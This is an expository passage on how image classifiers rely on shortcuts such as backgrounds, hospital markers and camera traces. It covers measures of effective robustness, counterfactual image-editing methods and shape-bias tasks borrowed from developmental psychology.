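Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on shifted images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still better on the shifted images, but it loses far more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to separate robustness from accuracy in general. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

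ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy.

To find β, they plotted the results of ordinary ImageNet networks and fitted a line. They first converted each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line. If the fitted line subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds, an ordinary network with a standard accuracy of 80% should score 64% on the shifted images, and one with 90% should score 80%. The first model in the example has an effective robustness of 75 − 64 = 11 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

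Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 designed or trained to be robust. Standard accuracy accounted for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy among ordinary networks. Most attempts to improve robustness made little difference on unaltered photographs, even when they worked against artificial noise or adversarial examples.

The main exceptions were models trained on much larger collections, and even these gained little. One trained on 300 million images reduced the drop in accuracy on a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another trained on the same images showed no gain. But on pictures of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet categories, extra data gave some models an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points.

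The size of a drop also depends on how the test images were chosen. For ImageNet-A, researchers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the test is more informative about that model than about others. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it, while for stronger networks each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

Effective robustness compares a model with its predecessors, so a model with a value of zero may still rely on shortcuts. For example, a network that relies on grass to recognise cows can have a value of zero if the ordinary networks that define the baseline rely on grass to the same degree.

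### What changed with CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was much more accurate on ObjectNet and several other shifted tests than Taori and colleagues' trend line predicted. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cow", so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues investigated why CLIP improved on earlier models. It differed from those models in the number and source of its training images, its use of text during training and testing, and its loss function. They varied these factors separately, for example by training models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions instead of category labels. They concluded that the greater diversity of CLIP's training images explained most of the improvement, and that the captions themselves contributed little or nothing.

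This has two possible explanations. Training on diverse images may lead a model to rely on features that stay with the object across settings, because no single background appears with a category often enough to help identify it. Or the hundreds of millions of web images used to train CLIP may already include teapots on beds and chairs on their sides, in which case ObjectNet would differ less from CLIP's training data than from ImageNet.

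Qizhou Wang and colleagues looked for backgrounds that lower CLIP's accuracy, and published the resulting test, CounterAnimal, in 2024. For each animal, it compares photographs with a background where CLIP did well to photographs with one where it did badly, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. CLIP models lost considerable accuracy on the second group, more than networks trained on ImageNet did. Larger CLIP models, and those trained on more carefully selected data, lost less accuracy.

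As with ImageNet-A, the choice of images affects the comparison. CLIP's results determined which backgrounds went into the difficult group, so the test is bound to look worse for CLIP than for models that weren't used to choose the images. The test is good evidence that training on a huge and varied collection leaves some dependence on setting, but weaker evidence that CLIP depends on setting more than older networks do.

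### Learning "dog" from some breeds and meeting others

A photograph of a polar bear on grass tests only whether the classifier relies on the setting, because the classifier has already learned from other photographs of polar bears. To test whether it can extend a category to unfamiliar subclasses, researchers must control which subclasses it sees in training.

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) used photographs from ImageNet to test networks on unseen subclasses. They grouped ImageNet's categories into broader classes, such as "dog" or "bear", and randomly divided the categories in each class into two halves. They trained a network on one half, using only the broad labels, and tested it on the other. In one task, the network learned "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and was tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. It learned "ape" from gibbons and orangutans and was tested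 on gorillas and chimpanzees.

WordNet's hierarchy groups ImageNet's categories by meaning, so umbrellas and roofs both come under "covering" although they look very different. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that the members of a class shared visible characteristics and classes at the same level were about equally broad. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on their four tasks. The last column gives its accuracy on the new subclasses after the researchers retrained its final layer on labelled photographs of them.

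| Task | Subclasses per class | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses | New subclasses, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad classes of all sorts | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| 30 narrower classes of all sorts | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 classes of living things | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| 26 classes of artefacts | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points. Still, random guessing would score less than 8% on any of the tasks, so the learned categories did extend to many unfamiliar members. The drop was largest for artefacts, where the network might learn "pot" from teapots and Dutch ovens and then have to recognise coffeepots and cauldrons. The tasks differ in the number of classes and training images, so the larger drop doesn't prove that artefacts are harder in general.

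All the photographs came from ImageNet, so they were collected and labelled the same way, which rules out some of the causes that complicate the ObjectNet results. But the setting could still change with the subclass. In the task with living things, the network learned "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and was tested on brown bears and polar bears. If it mislabelled a polar bear, it might have been relying on dark fur or on the absence of ice.

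The choice of which subclasses to train on and which to test on also made a large difference. Compared with a random split, networks did much better when Santurkar and colleagues divided closely related subclasses between training and testing, and much worse when they kept them together. We would expect this if categories extend by resemblance to familiar examples. A classifier that had found something common to all dogs should have been less sensitive to the choice of breeds.

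People were far better than the networks at extending the classes to new subclasses. Online workers saw 20 photographs from each of two unnamed groups and then sorted 12 new ones. Their accuracy was only slightly lower with new subclasses than with familiar ones, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than people on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones.

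Santurkar and colleagues left out the group names to stop people from using prior knowledge. But someone who sees bloodhounds and Pekinese will think "dogs" without being told, and has probably seen other breeds before. The human results therefore show that the classes make sense and that the photographs contain enough evidence to sort them, but not that a person who had seen only two breeds would recognise a papillon.

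Retraining the last layer recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. This resembles the result on Waterbirds, where the embedding contained more information about the bird than the old last layer used. Here, however, the new last layer learned from labelled photographs of the same subclasses used in the test, so it could have learned to recognise papillons and Great Pyrenees separately, even if nothing in the embedding was common to all dogs. The result shows that the embedding distinguishes the new animals, but not that it groups them correctly.

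Santurkar and colleagues also tried training on repainted photographs, which raises shape bias. For a ResNet-18 classifying living things, this lowered accuracy on familiar subclasses from 92.0% to 79.2% and on new ones from 58.2% to 44.0%. The network also kept a smaller share of its accuracy on new subclasses, 55% compared with 63%. Texture may therefore help with recognising new members of a class. For example, a papillon and a bloodhound have very different outlines, but both have fur. Randomly covering parts of the training images and training on adversarial examples helped by a few points at most.

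This design is hard to repeat with a vision-language model trained on captioned web images. The captions probably mention bloodhounds, papillons and most other subclasses in ImageNet, so the experimenter can't be sure any of them is new to the model. A high score could mean that the model's category extends well to unseen subclasses, or that the training data included nearly all of them.

### Scans from other hospitals and a tag on a horse

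Researchers have less control when they study classifiers built for practical use, because someone else has often collected the training images. They usually start an audit with a suspicious result and work back to the cue behind it.

John Zech and colleagues described the pneumonia program that relied partly on recognising the hospital in a 2018 paper. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and tested it at a third. The chance that it would give a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it was 0.931 on new scans from the first two systems and 0.815 at the third. Networks could also correctly identify which of the two systems a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time.

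Neither result proves that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Patients and equipment at the third hospital may have been different, and a network can detect which hospital a scan came from without that affecting its prediction. So the researchers selected training scans in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. With the unequal rates, the score on new scans from the same two hospitals rose, but the score at the third hospital did not. Since the researchers had changed only how strongly the hospital predicted the disease, this is direct evidence that networks use the hospital when it helps them predict the disease. It doesn't identify every feature that networks use to recognise the hospital.

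In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training scans with COVID-19 largely came from different sources than those without it. The networks were almost perfect on new scans from the same sources but much worse on scans from elsewhere. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image instead of the lungs. Such maps can mislead, so the researchers also moved markers from one scan to another and found that the networks' scores changed. This showed that the markers affected the predictions, but not that they explained the whole loss of accuracy.

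The best-known case involves a simpler, older type of image classifier, not a deep network. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described how it recognised horses in a standard collection of pictures. A map of the pixels that influenced its answers highlighted the bottom left corner of some pictures, where a photographer's website had added a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the picture "horse", and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled that picture "horse". Nothing else in the car picture suggested a horse, so the tag must have caused the answer.

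### Traces of the camera

A person can see the tag in the corner of a horse picture. Photographs also carry traces that people can't see, because cameras process light differently and saving an image can change its pixels slightly. For example, JPEG, the usual format for photographs, discards fine detail to save space.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether such traces reach the embedding. Without changing the 47 encoders they studied, the parts of networks that turn an image into an embedding, they trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to predict how each image had been processed. For some vision-language models, the classifier identified which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 17% by chance. It was usually least accurate for encoders trained without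 labels or text.

Testing whether an encoder can identify the camera is harder, partly because people use different cameras for different subjects. An encoder might recognise a bird and guess that the photographer had used a long lens. To prevent this, the researchers hid the central 95% of each photograph and used different photographers for training and testing. With nine camera makers, random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. All the vision-language models exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. These accuracies are too low to identify a camera's maker reliably, but they show that the embedding contains information about it.

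A trace can be present without interfering with recognising the content. To test for interference, Ramos and colleagues gave each test photograph the label most common among the training photographs with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy hardly changed when they compressed all the training photographs differently from the test photograph, but for some models it changed a great deal in artificial setups where compression varied with category. Accuracy fell when only photographs from the wrong categories shared the test photograph's compression, because they then ranked as more similar to it, and rose when only those from the right category did.

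In a second test, researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a recent smartphone and an older digital camera, from the same angle and under the same conditions. Given one photograph from a pair, an encoder had to find the other among photographs of different things. This was harder when the photographs of different things came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. In one case, the share of correct first choices fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. In the additional errors, the shared camera type made photographs of two different things more similar to the encoder than the two photographs of the same thing.

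The paired photographs show that traces too faint for people to notice can compete with an object's identity in the embedding. They don't settle the origin of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in adversarial examples, which might come from cats' fur or from the phones that photographed the cats.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suspected that encoders keep these traces because the way a training photograph was taken or saved is correlated with what it shows. In LAION, a very large collection of web images with captions, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, compression settings are only weakly linked to category, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The value is 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and networks trained on that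 version were more sensitive to the traces. But the two versions also differ in size and variety, so the researchers needed an experiment to test whether the stronger link caused the greater sensitivity.

Researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet category, varied the share of its training photographs that had this setting, and gave the rest a random setting. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset. The stronger the link between setting and category, the more information about compression the network's embedding contained, and the more compression interfered with recognising the content. With a strong link, accuracy fell on ordinary test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same link, so the network had learned to use the JPEG setting as a shortcut.

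A similar experiment with LAION used natural differences between cameras. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images in which topic and camera settings were linked strongly, moderately or weakly. Models trained on the strongly linked set were the most affected by the camera and the worst at recognizing content. The sets also differed in their mix of topics, so the effect of the link is harder to isolate than in the JPEG experiment.

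The ResNet-50 trained with a strong link between JPEG compression and category also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, though Stojnić and colleagues had linked neither to category. It seems to have learned to use fine pixel-level traces of many kinds. When they changed colours, blurred images and removed colour during ordinary ImageNet training, sensitivity to both processing and cameras fell sharply. This differs from the Whac-A-Mole pattern on UrbanCars, where reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another.

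The same changes improved the ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. This gain may come from greater shape bias rather than the missing camera traces, since distorting colours and blurring images also raised shape bias in earlier experiments, and sketches have little texture. A more selective method added one layer to a finished encoder and trained that layer to hide JPEG settings while changing the embedding as little as possible. This also improved accuracy on many shifted test sets, most of all for the vision-language models and other encoders that had been most sensitive to the traces. For less sensitive encoders, such as DINOv2, it sometimes lowered accuracy.

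## Editing one property of an image

Ramos and colleagues photographed the same objects with two cameras, so the photographs in each pair differed in little except the camera. Few properties can be isolated this way. Nobody can photograph a cow with and without its horns at the same moment, or move it from a meadow to a beach without changing its pose. Researchers therefore often make a counterfactual edit to an existing photograph, changing one property and keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then compare the classifier's outputs for the original and the edited copy.

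### Measuring the effect of an edit

Let x_i be a photograph, x_i′ its edited copy and s_c the classifier's score for category c. Over n photographs, the average effect of the edit is

effect = (1/n) Σ_i [s_c(x_i) − s_c(x_i′)].

Suppose a classifier gives three photographs of cows on grass "cow" scores of 9, 7 and 5. After an editor replaces the grass with sand, the scores are 6, 7 and 2. The scores fall by 3, 0 and 3, so the average effect is 2. Wang and Lu use the same difference in score for single images.

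A score can fall without changing the label. The classifier still labels the first cow correctly on sand if the next-best category, "camel", has a score of 4. A test that counted only errors would miss the effect, even though a fall of 3 in the "cow" score divides the odds of "cow" against "camel", exp(s_cow − s_camel), by about 20. Because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, the difference between two categories' scores is a safer measure than one score alone. Averages can also hide effects. If sand lowers the score by 3 for half the cows and raises it by 3 for the rest, the average effect is zero, although the classifier uses the ground for every cow.

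A trained classifier normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so if two images differ only in the ground, the ground must have caused any difference in their scores. A correlation among ordinary photographs doesn't show that the ground is the cause, since cows photographed on beaches may also be further away or partly hidden.

A heat map, which highlights the pixels that influence a score, is also weaker evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* that gradient-based maps, which estimate the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, are only weakly faithful to the model's decision. Even a faithful map shows only a location, not which property the classifier uses there. If it highlights a cow's flank, the classifier could be using the colour, the hair texture or the outline of the belly.

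The causal conclusion depends on the edit changing only the intended property. If the program that adds the sand also blurs the cow's legs, the blur may have lowered the score. Chen and colleagues point out that blanking out part of an image has a similar problem, because the result may look unlike any natural photograph.

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, treat editing as a calculation in a causal model. Their program first infers whatever the listed properties don't determine, such as pose and lighting. It then sets one property to a new value and generates the image again. They use four tests of the result:

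- Composition: if the program runs without changing any property, it should return the original image.
- Reversibility: if it changes a property and then changes it back, it should also return the original.
- Effectiveness: a separate program should detect the new value of the property in the edited image.
- Identity preservation: the edited image should still resemble the original in other respects.

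An editor can pass the first three tests and still confound an experiment. Suppose it adds a fence whenever it replaces grass with sand, and removes the fence when it restores the grass. The sand is easy to detect and reversing the edit recovers the original image, but a fall in the "cow" score might be due to the fence.

### Edits that should and should not change the label

A classifier that labels images by the kind of thing they show should keep its label after an edit that leaves the kind unchanged, such as moving a cow to a beach or splashing mud on its coat. The label should change if the edit changes the kind, such as replacing the cow with a horse in the same meadow.

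A classifier that labelled every image "cow" would pass every test that changed only the background behind a cow and fail every test that replaced the cow with a horse. A classifier that changed its answer after any edit would have the opposite result. Researchers therefore need both kinds of edit and should report the results separately.

Experimenters also have to decide which edits belong to which kind. In Keil's stories about altered animals, the listener at least knew that the animal had been born a raccoon, but an edited photograph has no such history. If an editor gives a cow a glazed china surface, the picture may show a china cow or a living cow with a strange coat. Experimenters usually choose between these interpretations by asking people, who may disagree.

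### Swapping backgrounds

The oldest of the three main methods is cutting out an object and pasting it onto another background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020), using ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes. They first tested models on images with the object removed, and found that the models could often still classify the images correctly from the background.

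That result shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but not that a classifier uses it when the object is visible. To test this, the researchers made two sets of composite images. In MIXED-SAME, each object appears on a background from another photograph of the same class. In MIXED-RAND, the background is random and gives no information about the label. The background gap is

background gap = accuracy on MIXED-SAME − accuracy on MIXED-RAND.

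Xiao and colleagues compared MIXED-RAND with another set of composites rather than with the original photographs. Cutting and pasting leaves visible edges and mismatched lighting, which could cause errors on their own, but both composite sets have these faults, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely removes their effect. They found that models misclassified objects because of the background, especially when it came from a different class.

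The accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds slightly understates the harm done by a wrong background, because some random backgrounds come from the right class by chance. If the nine classes are equally common, about one in nine does. Suppose a classifier gets 90% right on matching backgrounds and 72% on mismatched ones. Its accuracy on MIXED-RAND is 90/9 + 72 × 8/9 = 74%, so the gap is 16 points, although a mismatched background lowers accuracy by 18. The gap also depends only on accuracy, so it misses any background effect that lowers a score without changing the predicted label.

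Another option is to remove the original background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise. Like most natural photographs, the noise varies more at coarse scales than in fine detail. None of these backgrounds is completely neutral, since white is common in product photographs and black in night photographs. If a classifier's accuracy is similar on all three, the choice of replacement probably matters little.

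### Edits specified in words

Cutting and pasting can change an object's surroundings but not its material or the weather. Image generators can make these changes from a written description. *LANCE* (Prabhu et al., 2023) automates the process to look for weaknesses in trained models. A language model changes one part of a photograph's description, for example from "a cow in a meadow" to "a cow in the snow". A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match, starting from a reconstruction of the original so that the rest of the scene stays similar. The language model can suggest many changes, so researchers don't have to list every possible shortcut in advance.

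But the image generator also learned from photographs, so it may have learned the same associations as the classifier. If the prompt is for a cow in the snow, the generator might also give the cow a thicker coat, because cattle in snowy photographs often have one. The "cow" score could then fall because of the coat. Rasal and colleagues warn that control through text alone is often too imprecise for counterfactual reasoning about real images.

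More recent work uses the model's own explanation to decide what to edit. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model a question about an image and then ask it to explain its answer. In one example, the model mentioned the stringed surface of a racket, so an image editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, like a paddle's. When the researchers repeated the question, the model gave the same answer and again mentioned the strings, which were no longer there.

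An unchanged answer doesn't always count as a failure. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still correctly answer "car" after an editor removes the headlights, because the other parts are enough. It fails only if it still cites the headlights. As with cue suppression, an unchanged label therefore doesn't show that a classifier ignores the edited cue.

A response passes if a language model judges that both the answer and the explanation fit the edited image. Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 image-question pairs. Average scores ranged from 0.44 out of 1 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Replacing the language model that extracted the cues and judged the responses lowered Gemini's score by 0.06 to 0.08, while changing the image editor made a difference of about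 0.01.

If a model fails the test, its answer or explanation conflicts with the edited image. Passing is weaker evidence, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, because a model might give a suitable explanation without using the cue it mentions.

### Checking where an edit changed the image

Ding and colleagues check each edit automatically before they use it. One program finds the object the edit was supposed to change, and another outlines it. If the edit adds an object, they outline it in the edited image, since it isn't in the original. They widen the outline slightly and align the edited image with the original, so that a small shift of the whole scene doesn't count as a change.

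They then mark each pixel as changed if its colour, nearby edges or local structure differs enough between the two images. The program accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and less than 30% of those outside it have changed. If an edit fails, the program tries once more. About a fifth of the failed edits pass on the second attempt, and the researchers exclude the rest.

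These limits are loose. In a million-pixel image where a cow covers 200,000 pixels, an edit to the cow could pass after changing just over 20,000 of the cow's pixels and almost 240,000 pixels around it. The check also can't detect whether the right property changed. A program asked to remove a cow's horns might also enlarge its head, and both changes could fall inside the outline.

Even so, the check's results agreed well with human judgments. On 128 edits, its validity labels matched one annotator's in 115 cases and the other's in 122. The two annotators agreed with each other in only 111.

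*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can alter an image only inside a region chosen in advance. This prevents accidental changes elsewhere, such as a new fence behind a cow, instead of checking for them afterwards. However, a strict limit could make some images unnatural. If the region covers a cow's horns but not their shadow, removing the horns will leave the shadow in place.

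### Edits that flip the classifier

The methods so far start with a chosen property and measure its effect. In a third method, a program searches for a small edit that changes the classifier's answer, and people then look at the edited image to see what changed. This can reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected.

The search could produce an adversarial example, with no visible change to interpret. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model to keep the images realistic. At each step, the classifier guides the image towards another category, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The method also keeps each step close to the direction given by a second classifier that resists adversarial examples. The edits looked more realistic than those of two earlier methods, and people in a user study found the changed features more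 meaningful.

If the original classifier relies on fine patterns that people can't see, the method's second, robust classifier suppresses the changes that would have exposed them. The edits may show what the robust classifier uses as well as what the original one uses.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, edit the embedding instead of searching through the pixels. A visual foundation model is a large network whose embeddings serve many different tasks. The researchers leave this network unchanged and train a decoder to turn its embeddings back into images. They also use a dictionary of directions in the embedding, each of which ideally corresponds to one visible property. To edit an image with embedding z, they calculate

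z′ = z + δ_k v_k,

where v_k is a direction from the dictionary and δ_k is the size of the step. They limit the step so that the property stays within the range found in real images. The decoder then produces the edited picture. On a simple artificial dataset this took about a fiftieth of a second per image, compared with 30 to 50 seconds for methods that search step by step.

To find the properties that matter to a classifier, the program tries each direction in turn and counts how many edits flip the classifier's answer at three stages. First, it uses a simple approximation of the classifier to predict which edits will flip the answer. Next, it generates those images and runs the real classifier on them. Finally, it counts a flip as verified only if the edited image's own embedding has also moved in the intended direction.

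Bender and colleagues tested this with a planted cue. They trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on images selected so that the fireboats appeared with jets of water. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 444 predicted flips, 109 actual flips and 92 verified ones. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second by predicted flips alone, with 309, but only four were verified. The test was easier than a search for an unknown shortcut, because they had used the water-jet direction to select the training images. The method also couldn't reveal a shortcut if the dictionary had no direction for it.

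They also examined a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs of freight and passenger railway cars. The top directions included graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a shortcut for freight cars, and railway tracks, which was a new finding. Many of the edits along the tracks direction replaced the whole scene with a view down the rails, often with no railway car. The classifier still labelled these pictures "freight car", so it can give that label to empty track, but the edits don't show how much the tracks matter when a car is visible. On real photographs with tracks, it mislabelled only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars.

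When the researchers retrained the classifier on edited images to make it ignore the tracks, average accuracy across the four combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The same procedure raised accuracy on the planted fireboat task from 95.5% to 98.1%. Accuracy rose most on images without a water jet, from 93.4% to 98.1%, as one would expect if the classifier had relied on the jet.

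### Why one edit changes several properties

Bender and colleagues also explain why many flipping edits change more than one property. Earlier fast methods move the embedding along the shortest route to the boundary between two categories. If the classifier uses several properties, that route changes all of them.

A classifier might score "cow" against "camel" as 2b + g, where b measures how cow-like the body is and g how grassy the ground is. The label changes when the score falls below zero. A photograph with b = 2 and g = 1 has a score of 5. The smallest edit that brings the score to zero subtracts 2 from b and 1 from g, a distance of about 2.24. Changing only the body would take a step of 2.5, and changing only the ground would take a step of 5. The smallest edit therefore makes the animal less cow-like and the ground less grassy, and someone looking at the picture can't tell how much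 each change contributed.

In the researchers' example with celebrity faces, the label was blond hair, which was correlated in the training data with being female and wearing makeup. A single edit by an older method changed all three attributes. The researchers' method moves along one direction at a time, so it can edit hair and sex separately.

However, editing one property can fail to flip the label. If the classifier relies equally on two cues and the edit changes only one, the cues now point to different labels, and the classifier could output either. Requiring every edit to flip the label therefore favours edits that change several properties. The average effect defined earlier doesn't have this bias, because it also includes small changes in the score.

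The railway tracks need another explanation, because even moving along a single direction changed the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that face pictures vary continuously while ImageNet photographs fall into separate groups, so the decoder may have to jump from one kind of scene to another. Their check confirms that the intended property changed, but not that everything else stayed the same.

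### Edits that change the material

Most of these studies focus on edits that should not change the object's category. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes edits that should change it. The paper tests segmentation models, which mark the pixels belonging to whatever object a user names. Each edited image has one valid name and one misleading name, and a good model marks the object when given the valid name and rejects the misleading one.

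The benchmark has three types of edit:

- Surface pattern: a suitcase gets the markings of a giraffe. "Suitcase" is still valid and "giraffe" is misleading.
- Surroundings: a teddy bear sits in the snow. "Teddy bear" is valid and "polar bear" is misleading.
- Material: an aeroplane becomes a cloud of the same shape. "Cloud" is now valid and "real airplane" is misleading.

The first two edits preserve the category, and the third changes it. The table shows how often each system accepted the misleading name. The last row is for SAM 3 combined with GPT-5.5, a language model that checks the proposed answer.

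| System | Surface pattern | Surroundings | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1% | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% |

SAM 3 rarely accepted a name suggested by the pattern or the surroundings, but it usually accepted the original object's name after the material had changed. A system that relied only on outline would also pass the two tests that preserve the category and fail the one that changes it. For 37.8% of the material edits, SAM 3 marked the object under the misleading name and failed to mark it correctly under the valid one. For about another 28%, it marked the object under both names.

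Grounded SAM 2 made the first of these errors at a rate of just 2.5%, but only because it accepted almost any name. Adding GPT-5.5 to SAM 3 more than halved the errors on material but raised errors on surroundings from 7.9% to 12.0%.

The names may explain some of the errors on material. People often call a crystal dove a dove, so only the word "living" makes "living dove" wrong. A model that recognised the crystal but gave little weight to the adjective would make the same errors as one that relied on shape. The valid names for these edits also often refer to a substance, which may be harder to mark than an ordinary object.

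These percentages also don't measure the effects of the edits as defined earlier, because SAM 3 might accept "polar bear" for some teddy bears even in a bedroom. To measure the snow's effect, one would have to subtract the rate for the original photographs.

Liang and colleagues generated 48,423 edited samples and kept 2,146, or 4.4%. Human annotators removed poor edits, and three experts reviewed the rest. An image stayed in the benchmark if at least two of the experts found the edit reliable and the names correct. This filtering makes the remaining answers more trustworthy but removes many borderline cases. Some of the remaining images may still be debatable, such as one of a skateboarder in the snow where "snowboarder" counts as wrong.

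### Removing a cue inside the network

All these tests remove or change a cue in the image. Wang and Lu instead replace a cue's activations inside the network with those from an edited copy of the image, and they report that classifiers keep using cues after their removal. This could seem to undermine every test that works by editing, because an unchanged score wouldn't mean much if a classifier still used the grass after an editor had removed it.

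An ordinary image classifier processes each image independently, so grass that is absent from the edited copy can't affect that copy's score. In the experiment, the cue's effect persisted only when the researchers replaced its activations in a later layer, after its influence had already spread.

They compare the effect of each replacement with the effect of editing the image:

W_l = (original score − score after replacement at layer l) / (original score − score for the edited image).

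Suppose the "cow" score is 8 with grass and 5 without it. If replacing the activations in an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, then W = 2.7/3 = 0.9, meaning the replacement removes 90% of the grass's effect. If the same replacement in a later layer lowers the score only to 7.7, then W = 0.1. For 86% to 93% of the image-cue pairs in Waterbirds and UrbanCars, W fell to a low level and stayed there. This typically happened 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

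A small effect from a late replacement therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores the cue. Editing the image avoids this problem because the change reaches every layer. The percentages also don't measure how often classifiers rely on backgrounds in general, because Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue from the image lowered the score by at least a set amount.

Editing an image has a different limitation in that something has to replace the cue. In one comparison on Waterbirds, Wang and Lu removed the background cue from images and measured how far the classifier's predictions were from its predictions for reference copies, from which a different procedure had removed the cue. The average distance was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the distance between predictions for the original image and the reference copy. It would have been 0 if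 both procedures had produced the same picture, so they presumably left different content behind the bird, and the classifier responded to that too.

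## Learning new categories in tasks from psychology

When experimenters invent a category, they make every member and decide which features the members share. They lack this control over a familiar category such as cows. Editing a photograph of a cow doesn't change what a classifier has already learned about cows, and nobody has a full record of the cow images used to train a large model. Experimenters can also give people and networks the same invented objects and much the same task. Earlier experience still influences how both learn, but the category is new to them.

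Invented objects also let researchers separate cues that usually occur together. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) point out that shape and texture go together in ordinary pictures, so a network that classifies by texture could still predict the brain activity of someone who classifies by shape. They provide image sets for testing networks on 30 findings from the psychology of vision. One set shows unfamiliar blobs, which people easily match to versions drawn with small lines or letters.

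### Extending a new name

The standard naming task comes from a 1988 study by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it a made-up name, such as "dax". The child then sees other objects and has to say which are also daxes. Some have the same shape as the first object, and others match it in another way, such as size or texture. Children tend to choose the objects with the same shape. This preference is called the shape bias in word learning. In the study, it was stronger in older children than in younger ones, and strongest in adults.

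A learner needs some bias because one example fits many meanings. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal", "white thing" or the name of that one rabbit. A network whose training images fit several rules faces the same problem.

Children don't apply the shape bias to every word. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) describes later experiments by Landau's group in which three-year-olds extended a new noun by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture. The children therefore noticed colour and texture, and treated shape as a guide to nouns in particular.

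Shape is an imperfect guide to what an artefact is for. *Objects' Shape, Not Function, Found to Be Key in Early Language Development* (Maugh, 1998) describes another of Landau's experiments, in which children were more likely to use the word "comb" for a comb-shaped piece of writing paper than for a toy rake or a plastic fork, although the rake and the fork could have served as combs. If an artefact's use determines its kind, these children named things by appearance rather than by kind. But people also call a toy dog a dog, so a child who says "comb" may not believe that the paper really is one.

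### The naming task for networks

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues gave the task to Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Inception could not learn a word, so they compared its embeddings of three pictures: a new object, one that matched it in shape, and one that matched it in colour. They gave the new object the name of the match with the closer embedding. The shape bias is the share of tests in which the shape match was closer, so 50% means no preference.

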